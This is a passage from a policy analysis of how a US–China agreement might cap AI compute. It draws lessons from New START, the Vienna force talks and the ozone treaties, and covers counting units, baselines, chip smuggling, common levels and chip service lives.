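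Either manoeuvre would be easier with compute. A company can install chips in a third country and use them remotely, as Chinese firms already do with roughly a million H100-equivalents. A government could also transfer a cluster to its armed forces or a university and argue that the agreement did not cover it. Earlier talks on forces in central Europe had failed because the two sides could not agree on how many troops the East had, so the 1991 settlement was a considerable achievement. A compute agreement would have to settle which chips count, and from what date, before either side had much reason to move them.

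### New START: one final deadline

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, is the closest nuclear precedent for a convergence schedule. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including empty ones. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to meet these limits. Unlike START I, it had no interim limits.

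New START also changed the counting rules. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles and counted each bomber as one warhead. Between July 2009 and February 2011, the American total fell from 5,916 to 1,800 and Russia's from 3,897 to 1,537. Neither government dismantled nearly that many weapons in that time, and the totals fell mainly because of the new rules.

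When New START began, the United States was above all three limits, by 182 deployed missiles and bombers, 250 warheads and 324 total launchers. Russia exceeded only the limit on total launchers, by 65. It was 179 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers and 13 below the limit on warheads. Reif (2011) noted in *Breaking Down the First New START Data Exchange* that Russia had already nearly met the 2018 requirements.

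The two governments exchanged figures every six months. The US State Department published the totals in fact sheets, including the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) and its editions of 2012, 2014 and 2015. These are the declared figures for most of the exchanges up to the deadline, with "launchers" again meaning deployed missiles and bombers:

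| Date | US launchers | Russian launchers | US warheads | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 521 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| September 2011 | 822 | 516 | 1,790 | 1,566 |
| March 2012 | 812 | 494 | 1,737 | 1,492 |
| September 2012 | 806 | 491 | 1,722 | 1,499 |
| March 2013 | 792 | 492 | 1,654 | 1,480 |
| September 2013 | 809 | 473 | 1,688 | 1,400 |
| March 2014 | 778 | 498 | 1,585 | 1,512 |
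| September 2014 | 794 | 528 | 1,642 | 1,643 |
| March 2015 | 785 | 515 | 1,597 | 1,582 |
| March 2016 | 741 | 521 | 1,481 | 1,735 |
| September 2016 | 681 | 508 | 1,367 | 1,796 |
| February 2018 | 652 | 527 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| *Limit from February 2018* | *700* | *700* | *1,550* | *1,550* |

The American lead in launchers shrank from 361 to 125. The United States cut 230 launchers, while Russia added only six. Kristensen points out in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* that Russia could have built many more and still complied. Russia had this room because the American military had insisted on a higher launcher limit than Russia proposed. If the United States only froze its compute, Chinese building would have to close the whole gap, and New START offers no example of that.

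### The Russian rise above the limit

Russia's warhead count dropped to 1,400 in 2013, then climbed to 1,796 by September 2016, which was 246 above the final limit with seventeen months left to meet it.

The first political row came after Russia declared one more warhead than the United States in September 2014. FAS's *New START Treaty Count* (2015) recounts that American hawks accused Russia of expanding its arsenal while Russian media celebrated parity. It argues that both were wrong, because the totals rise and fall whenever a submarine goes in for overhaul or a new missile replaces an old one. Compute counts published twice a year would likely attract similar headlines about routine changes.

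Kile's *Russian–US nuclear arms control and disarmament* reports that some American analysts took the 2016 rise in Russian warheads as a sign that Russia might leave the treaty and ignore the final limit. Others thought the rise was temporary. FAS's *New START Data Shows Russian Warhead Increase Before Expected Decrease* explained that Russia was bringing new Borei-class submarines into service, and Kile notes that the older submarines they were replacing would retire before 2018.

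The second group was right. Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* that Russia had cut 235 warheads in a year and was only 11 above the limit. By February 2018, Russia was 106 below the limit. To get there, it had to retire old weapons and also take warheads off some missiles that stayed in service.

Russia broke no rule, since the limit did not apply until the last day. But for more than a year Americans could not tell from the totals whether Russia was modernising its forces or preparing for breakout. An interim limit of, say, 1,650 warheads in 2016 would have tested Russia's intentions earlier. It would also have put Russia in violation over what turned out to be a handover between old and new submarines, unless Russia had retired the old ones first.

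This problem would arise more often with compute, because owners replace chips every few years and want the new ones running before they switch off the old. Interim ceilings still seem worth having, because a surplus of chips is useful immediately and a government that waited seven years for the first binding limit could lose its lead before it had any grounds to complain. The ceilings would need a fixed allowance for replacements and a scrapping deadline like the one in the 1922 treaty.

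### The objection that only the United States was cutting

The imbalance in the required cuts gave opponents of New START an argument against it. While the Senate was considering the treaty in 2010, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, led a campaign against it. The foundation's president, Edwin Feulner, argued that the treaty would "definitely" reduce American nuclear capacity but "wouldn't necessarily" reduce Russia's. He added that Russia would keep a ten-to-one advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

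The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The objection persisted after the vote, and the first figures, in June 2011, supported it. Collina wrote in *It's Official* that people who had followed the Senate debate might be surprised by how much Russia had already done. When Russia's warhead count peaked in 2016, Mac Thornberry, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, called the treaty a "mistake and a failure", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Numbers Games* reported.

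The objection was largely correct about the required cuts. Over the seven years, the United States gave up a quarter of its deployed warheads and 26 percent of its deployed launchers. Russia gave up 6 percent of its warheads and ended with slightly more launchers than it started with.

Supporters had several answers. Some of the American cuts gave up little military capability. By early 2017, the United States had removed 304 launchers of all kinds from its total, but FAS's *New START 2017* says most of these were "phantom" launchers, already retired but still counted because they contained certain equipment. The treaty also brought back inspections, which the United States would not have got by making the same cuts alone. Inspections had ended when START I expired in December 2009, and each country could now carry out up to 18 a year on the other's territory.

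A limit can restrain a country that is below it when the treaty begins. Russia later rose above the limit of 1,550 warheads but came back down in time for the deadline. In September 2022 it declared 1,549, one below the limit. Russia might have stopped there anyway, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The launcher limit never restrained Russia, so the critics had a point about launchers.

A compute schedule would attract the same complaint in a stronger form. In its early years, American companies would have to stop expanding while Chinese ones kept building. Supporters could reply that China was accepting a limit on its future growth and opening its data centres to inspection. But the argument that made unequal nuclear cuts tolerable would be hard to apply to compute. The Pentagon concluded that even if Russia cheated and secretly built up its forces, this would have "little to no effect"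 on American ability to retaliate. Extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and destroy the attacker, whereas extra compute keeps adding AI workers, so the leading power gives up more with each stage.

The treaty's critics also worried about breakout, though this was mostly a Russian concern. The 125 additional American launchers carried fewer warheads than they could, and Russian officials often complained that the United States could quickly add more if the treaty collapsed. China would have the same complaint about a compute agreement that let the United States switch off chips and store them. Destroying the chips would remove the complaint but cost their owners much more.

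### After New START expired

The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, but the United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending most of the required information, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that the State Department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though the department thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Russia seems to have more or less kept to the limits for at least two years. But American officials could no longer rule out a small violation, which would be much harder to detect in compute than in missile silos.

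The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States never formally answered, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes this as a rejection. The day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said Russia was no longer bound by its obligations but promised to act with restraint. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. No negotiations were under way in December 2026.

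On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals.

### China's condition for nuclear talks

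China's traditional position is that it will not enter nuclear arms control with the United States and Russia until both have made deep cuts. Chinese officials repeated much of this in October 2026. On 16 October, disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang told the United Nations that the states with the largest arsenals should make further deep cuts as their "special, priority responsibility", according to Sputnik's *中国裁军大使* (2026). The same day, the foreign ministry in Beijing said the United States in particular had this responsibility, according to CRI's *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026). Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning also said it was unrealistic for the United States to demand that China join disarmament talks, according to Lenta.ru's *МИД Китая сделал заявление о требовании США к КНР* (2026).

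Five weeks later, Xi's statement for the Shenzhen meeting left the condition out. He may have softened his position, or he may just have wanted a pleasant summit. Trump's account suggests that the condition still stands. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will reduce the American arsenal by 2,000.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads and China's at about 600, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. If the United States cut 2,000 warheads, it would still have nearly three times as many as China. If Trump's paraphrase is accurate, China wants the United States to give up a large part of its lead before China stops building, but does not insist on equality.

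A compute schedule with an American pause partly achieves this. The United States would act first, but it would stop building without cutting anything. Beijing could reasonably answer that for nuclear weapons it asks for reductions, not just a pause. A cut in the same proportion as the 2,000 warheads would mean switching off more than half of America's AI chips, which no American government is likely to accept at the outset.

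China may also be more flexible about compute than about nuclear arms. Beijing loses little by staying out of nuclear talks, since it can keep expanding its arsenal while it waits. But American export controls already slow the growth of its compute, and an agreement that relaxed them would give China something it cannot get by waiting. The numerical balance may not decide whether China negotiates in either field. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In October 2026, China's embassy in Washington said that talks were possible if the United States respected China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中國駐美使館* (2026).

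## Choosing the unit, counting the starting stocks and setting the common level

The naval treaties measured fleets in tons, and START I counted each SS-18 missile as ten warheads. Before the United States and China could draw up a timetable for compute, they would have to agree on a unit, each side's baseline in that unit, and the common level. Each of these choices favours one side or the other.

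### Four possible units

The simplest unit is the chip. Inspectors can count chips in a rack without knowing how fast they run. But each generation is much faster than the last, so a cap on the number of chips would not hold compute still. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second and its successor, the B200, 2,250 trillion, according to figures that Blablová and Rahman collected. Suppose a country owns a million H100s and replaces them one for one with B200s:

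| | 1 million H100s | 1 million B200s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 2,275,000 | +128% |
| Power the chips draw | 700 MW | 1,000 MW | +43% |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 3.3 | 8.0 | +142% |

The count stays flat while compute more than doubles. Chip counts also understate growth in manufacturers' output. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in one quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but the computing power of those shipments doubled.

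Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity, the electricity it can supply to its computers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei complex in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and estimated a capacity of up to 286 megawatts for four buildings. Converting this into compute was harder. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running in the three buildings already in use, equal to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

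Power is more useful for checking a declaration than for setting a ceiling. A cap on power would penalise whichever side has the less efficient chips. The B200 performs about 2.4 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's Ascend 910B, so equal megawatts could leave the United States with far more compute. The cap would not stop growth either, because the country in the example could switch to 700,000 B200s and increase its compute by 59 percent while staying at 700 megawatts.

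Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its computing units. It matters most when a finished model is running, and ranking chips by bandwidth gives a different order from ranking them by processing speed. McGuire finds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia's H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a later-generation chip that Nvidia designed for China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76 percent of the H100's processing speed but 97 percent of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips would therefore look more valuable if the agreement measured bandwidth instead of processing speed.

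H100-equivalents are the best single unit. McGuire uses a similar measure to compare Chinese and American production. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses H100-equivalents. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Scher and colleagues argue that a chip's operations per second matter more than its memory or any other feature.

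That judgment looks weaker than it did in 2025. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A leading power could keep its H100-equivalents constant and still run many more AI workers each year by switching to chips with better memory. To address this, the schedule could also cap total memory bandwidth, much as the naval treaties limited gun size as well as tonnage.

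The main unit, the H100-equivalent, needs a precise definition because chips can work with numbers of different lengths and process shorter ones faster. Scher and colleagues define it by the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, while ChinaTalk uses 8-bit ones. On the 16-bit definition, a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, but Cottier and Bye use a rounded 2.5 for both the B200 and the slightly faster B300. For a million B200s, this difference changes the total by 225,000 H100-equivalents. The two governments would do best to attach a list that gives every chip model a fixed value, and to require a value for each new model before anyone installs it.

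China could object that these values reflect performance on paper. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C does about 60 percent of the H100's work in practice, compared with 76 percent on paper. If China filled its ceiling with 910Cs, it would get about a fifth less useful compute than the official figure. But real performance varies with the task and changes as software improves, so a unit based on it would give the parties something to argue about every year. It would be simpler to keep the paper values and let China ask for something else in return.

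### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Some critics think the whole exercise is misconceived. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Missiles sit in silos where an inspector can count them. An AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing in the inventory changes. The two countries compete, they say, over hours of chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (Their note says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the essay, which they edited.)

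No treaty could cap trained models or engineers, but a cap on chips would also limit hours of chip time, since a country cannot use more hours than its stock provides. It is hard to regulate what people do with chips because the same chip can be used for legal work or for writing phishing emails, but a limit on total stock applies regardless of use.

Chips are also easier to trace than most goods with civilian uses. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. Fewer than 20 facilities in the world fabricate the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Dodge and Hochberg also rely on this concentration, since they want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, including chips "already in the wild". A government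 would need to know where chips are to do that, though its policy could still work with more leaks than a treaty could.

Smuggling is a better argument for their side. They cite a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that a lost or stolen AI chip is hard to find again because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. So chips can be counted, but the count will contain errors, and the schedule has to work despite them.

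Dodge and Hochberg's deeper objection is that China would cheat and the United States would not. A better unit does not answer this objection, but the objection is a reason to put much more effort into finding the chips.

### Declaring and locating the chips

In the counting procedure that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country first declares every data centre that holds AI chips, counts the chips there and records them in a registry with their owner and location. Inspectors then visit the sites and check that a random sample of the chips is at the recorded location. Cameras and guarded perimeters show whether chips leave between visits. The procedure needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

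Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer took would show roughly where the chip was. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. They suggested a quicker route, fitting existing chips with a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case. Even that would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install, so the opening count would depend on inspectors.

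Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Tens of thousands of data centres exist, most without AI chips, and a government could scatter a hidden stock among several of them. They think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but few Chinese sites are that large. China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents would fill roughly 25 complexes like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, and Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or exceed that complex.

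The registry also needs a minimum site size, or it would have to include university laboratories and hobbyists. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, because they want to stop secret training. A schedule that limits total stock could set a higher minimum. If it ignored sites below 100 H100-equivalents and China had a thousand sites just under that size, the count would miss less than 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of China's stock.

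Inspectors can check declarations against manufacturers' records. The number of chips sold to a country, minus those since scrapped or shipped abroad, should roughly match what the country declares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* does a version of this using earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. A treaty could require manufacturers to provide their actual sales ledgers. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. At their paper values, those chips come to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If China declared only half that many, inspectors would have good reason to ask questions.

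Trade records can reveal some undeclared chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with chip smuggling. China would have to declare any smuggled chips for the baseline to be accurate. Because its companies would have bought them in breach of American law, China would probably want a promise that no one will be prosecuted over a declaration.

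Outsiders see very little without access to such records. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on verified Chinese systems give only a lower bound.

### Chips abroad and chips for rent

An agreement could assign each chip to the country where it is located, or to the home country of the company that owns it or the company that uses it. By location, about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China and the other 18 percent in third countries, according to Epoch AI. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is then about 7 to 1. Counts by owner and by user also differ, because most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate count by user. The ratio can range from about 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1 depending on how the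 agreement counts the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely.

A rule based only on location would be easy to evade. Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia without limit, and American companies could keep building in the Gulf during the pause. A rule based on ownership would stop the American building but barely limit the Chinese renting. At the end of 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran. Who uses a chip matters most for the balance of power, but customers can change from day to day.

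A reasonable compromise would count chips inside either country toward that country's total. A chip in a third country would count toward the party whose company holds a long lease on it, or toward the owner's country if there is no such lease. These rules would miss short rentals, so each side would also have to report them and keep them below a small share of its ceiling. The American licence rule of November 2026 may reduce this problem on the Chinese side, though an agreement that relaxed export controls could bring it back.

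### What a 20 percent undercount does

Suppose the United States has 18 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, but inspectors find only 1.6 million in China. The official ratio is then 11.25 to 1 instead of the true 9 to 1. An error of that size would not be surprising, because estimates of Chinese compute vary widely.

The effect on the schedule depends on how the parties write the interim ceilings. Here are three ways to give China a first ceiling of 6 million, which all come to the same thing if the count is right (figures in millions of H100-equivalents):

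| Rule for the first ceiling | Ceiling with a correct count | Ceiling with the undercount | China's true stock at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Baseline plus a quarter of the gap | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Three times the baseline | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

(The last column assumes that the missing 400,000 stay hidden.)

If the ceiling is a fixed number, China gains by hiding chips. If the ceiling is a multiple of the baseline, China loses twice as many chips as it hides, so it is tempted to declare chips that are broken or do not exist. The rule based on the gap comes closest to the intended result. Under that rule, China gains only 100,000 chips by hiding 400,000 at this stage. The gain grows at later stages but never exceeds the number hidden.

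If China left 400,000 chips out of its declaration by honest mistake and inspectors found them after it had reached its ceiling, it would be over the ceiling without having bought another chip. The agreement could allow late declarations for the first year or two and recalculate the ceilings when they come in.

A one-time mistake in the opening count matters less as stocks grow. If inspectors miss 0.4 million at the start and the common level is 18 million, China ends with 18.4 million, or 2 percent too much. But if they keep missing a fifth of everything China has, China will have 22.5 million when its official count reaches 18 million, 25 percent more than the United States. Tracking new chips from the factory is therefore more important than getting the opening count exactly right. It is also easier, at least for chips from the few foreign factories, though China would have to admit inspectors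 to its own.

### How the Vienna talks stalled over the count

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated for more than fifteen years over reducing their forces in central Europe, but never agreed on a count of those forces. The talks opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to 700,000 ground troops each, and by 1978 the Warsaw Pact had accepted the principle of equal ceilings.

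The two sides could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact already had in the area. In 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops, but Western governments believed the true number was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the Pact had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count and more than 255,000 by the Western count, so accepting the other side's count meant agreeing to a very different reduction.

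In December 1985 the Western governments offered to proceed without an agreed count and rely on stricter inspections instead. The United States would withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500. The two sides could not agree on the inspections either, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. Neither alliance had been in much hurry, so the argument over numbers may have been partly an excuse. But any government that wanted to delay a compute agreement could use the same kind of excuse.

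The 1985 offer took the right approach but came too late. Washington and Beijing could agree on the inspection rules first and start from a provisional baseline, which inspections would correct by a set date. The American pause could begin at once, since American companies know what they own. China's first-year ceiling could be set low enough to be safe even if its true stock were near the top of the estimates.

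### How the ozone treaties left time to inflate the baseline

A baseline can also fail when everyone agrees on it too early. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries a ten-year delay. Their consumption of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, had to stop rising in mid-1999 and end by 2010. Their baseline was average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, so they knew eight years in advance which years would set their allowance.

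The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced the earlier chemicals and that strongly warm the climate. It set different baseline years for different groups:

| | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
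| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

(Each baseline also includes a share of the country's allowance for HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants.)

The developed countries could not inflate their baseline, because the baseline years had already passed when they agreed to it. China had more than three years' notice of its baseline period. Its manufacturers also expected Beijing to divide the national quota according to each company's output in 2020 to 2022, so they added capacity and competed so hard for market share that HFC prices fell to cost or below. In December 2021 the government banned new plants for five common HFCs from the start of 2022. Prices rose steeply once the quotas applied in 2024.

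This is good evidence that companies produced to earn quota, since they had little other reason to sell at a loss for so long. It is less clear how much this production raised China's baseline. Demand for HFCs was growing anyway as they replaced older refrigerants, and the pandemic also pushed prices down.

In a compute schedule, the leading power would have even more to gain from a rush. China ends at the common level whatever its baseline, so extra chips before the count help it only in the early stages. If the United States pauses at its baseline and that becomes the common level, it permanently keeps every chip it installs before the count. It can also install them faster. Manufacturers worldwide add about 2.5 times as much compute each quarter as they did a year earlier, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If American stock grew at the 2.6-fold yearly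 rate that Li reports for the world, it would rise from 18 million H100-equivalents to about 47 million during a year's notice.

The parties should therefore choose a baseline date before the talks became public, as Kigali did for the developed countries. They would have to reconstruct the number of chips each side had on that date from sales records, which is less reliable than an inspection. Companies would also object to switching off chips they had bought since then. The parties could reduce this objection by letting companies keep the newer chips but counting them against future replacements.

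### Where to set the common level

The common level determines how much AI compute the two powers end up with together. With starting stocks of 18 million and 2 million, the main options look like this, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Common level | US change | Chinese change | Combined total (20 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, the American stock today | none | +16 | 36 |
| 10, the midpoint | −8 | +8 | 20 |
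| 8, if the world total stays constant and other countries grow by 4 | −10 | +6 | 16 |
| 6, an equal change in proportion | −12 | +4 | 12 |

Setting the level at the American stock is the easiest option for Washington, because nobody has to switch anything off. It also limits AI development the least, since the combined total rises by 80 percent. That is still a large slowdown, because at last year's growth rate the world's compute would rise by as much in about seven months.

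China would have trouble reaching 18 million from its own factories. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. A high common level could therefore be worth little to China in practice, as the cruiser quota of 1930 was to the United States.

Setting the common level at the midpoint, 10 million each, would leave the combined total unchanged. American owners would have to give up 44 percent of their stock, but they replace chips every few years, so much of the cut could come from not replacing old ones. China would need half as many new chips as under the first option. This level is much better if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole.

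A midpoint keeps the world total constant only if other countries' stocks also stay constant. If those stocks doubled from 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents, the common level would have to fall to 8 million to compensate. The two powers are unlikely to give up compute so that others can have more, and would probably try to bring those countries into the agreement.

Under the lowest option, the United States would cut its stock to a third and China would triple its own. Both stocks would change by the same factor, which sounds fair, but a two-thirds cut is hard to imagine outside an emergency.

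AI can keep improving while total compute stays constant, because algorithms get better and newer chips run models more efficiently. Moving capacity from the United States to China could also give the world a second country able to train frontier models. None of these levels would prevent large training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations, but a country with 10 million H100-equivalents could in theory perform that many in under two minutes.

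A deal would most likely start by setting the common level at the American stock, since a pause is already a lot to ask of the leading power. The two sides could agree to lower that level together after both have reached it. China would have reason to doubt that the reduction would ever come, but once it reached the common level it would have as much compute as the United States and as much to give up.

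## Drawing the two paths, with a worked example

Once the two countries agree on a baseline and a common level, they still have to decide how each gets from one to the other. The United States could stop growing its compute, shrink it, or hand over some of its chips, and how well each option works depends on how long chips last. China's path depends on how many chips it can make or buy each year.

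### How long AI chips stay in service

Estimates of a chip's service life range from under three years to nine. Much of the spread arises because some estimates measure when a chip breaks, others when it costs more to run than it earns, and others when it becomes too slow for the largest training runs.

Few chips break in a given year. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates from the records of Delta, an American research cluster, that 0.36 percent of A100s, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, and 0.82 percent of H100s are replaced each year. The H100 rate rests on about two failed cards in five months, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Commentators often quote a much higher figure, 9 percent a year, from Meta's account of training Llama 3. Zeoli explains that Meta was counting interruptions to the training job, and that a restart clears most memory errors.

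*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures on Delta, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more hardware to cope with interruptions. Those spare chips would count toward a country's cap.

The most pessimistic figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Its chips failed after about 2.8 years on average, so *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the world loses 30 percent of its compute each year. But *GATE* also reports that some of the original chips failed unexpectedly early and that replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* finds that more than 95 percent of the chips in the best-cooled part of Titan survived three years. Titan seems to have had unusual problems, and 30 percent is far too high for planning a treaty.

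Cloud companies keep chips for much longer than three years. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, according to Zeoli. The average chip served for less time, since companies kept installing these models after the launch. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

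Investors argue about a different number, the period over which companies spread a chip's cost in their accounts. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years, but Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who thinks chips' economic lives are much shorter. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right. That is a fair warning to shareholders, but an arms agreement has to count any working chip, whether or not it makes money.

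Chips drop out of frontier training sooner. For five recent designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last known use to train one of the ten largest models of the time. After that, owners can still use the chip to run finished models.

Six to eight years is a reasonable planning range for how long owners keep a chip running. A treaty that stopped companies from installing better chips could lengthen it, because companies now scrap working chips mainly to free electricity and space for better ones.

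### Four paths for the leading power

The least demanding path for the United States is to hold its stock flat. Owners could install new chips only after retiring old ones of equal capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. They would still gain, because 440,000 B200s match a million H100s and draw 37 percent less power. Many owners would therefore replace chips long before they wore out, and the American stock would become cheaper to run while its official size stayed the same.

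Holding the American stock flat at 100 would still be a sharp break from recent growth. If it grew at the recent world rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 676 in two years.

The United States could instead ban new installation altogether and let the stock shrink as chips retire. This sounds like a gentle, steady decline, but it would be almost no decline for several years and then a collapse, because most American chips are new. If installation had always grown about 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's sales data, 60 percent of the stock would be less than a year old and 84 percent less than two years old. Here is what would remain of a stock of 100 if every chip lasted exactly six or exactly eight years:

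| Years since the last installation | Six-year life | Eight-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 94 | 99 |
| 4 | 84 | 97 |
| 5 | 60 | 94 |
| 6 | 0 | 84 |
| 7 | 0 | 60 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Real chips would not all retire at the same age, so the drop would be less sudden. But the decline would follow the same general pattern, which suits neither country. China would see hardly any American reduction in the first three years, when it most needs a sign of good faith. The United States would then lose most of its compute within about two years unless it resumed installing chips in time. A ban on new chips works as a temporary measure, but it needs a floor to keep American compute from falling below the common level.

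The same age pattern affects a country that holds its stock flat. If hardware lasts six years, owners would have to replace 24 percent of the stock in the fifth year and 60 percent in the sixth. A sudden order of that size could look like preparation for breakout, so the agreement should encourage owners to spread replacements over several years.

A faster reduction means switching off working chips and then destroying or storing them. The breakout threat from stored chips fades with time. By Epoch AI's median, a chip stored two years after its release would have about two years of frontier training left, so two years in storage would use that up. The chip could still run finished models, so the threat would never disappear entirely.

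The last option is to transfer chips to China. This narrows the gap twice as much as a cut of the same size, because each chip leaves the US stock and joins China's. With stocks of 100 and 10, moving 45 units would make the two countries equal at 55 without either building more chips. To meet at 60, the United States could transfer 40 units, and China would have to make or buy only 10 more.

Washington already allows some chip sales to China, though for commercial reasons. A January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. They think it could allow as many as 2 million sales, while the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates up to one million. Selling new chips raises China's stock but, unlike a transfer, does not lower America's. The Institute for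 Progress was concerned that making chips for China might leave fewer for American customers. That conflict would largely disappear during an American pause, because American companies could not install the extra chips.

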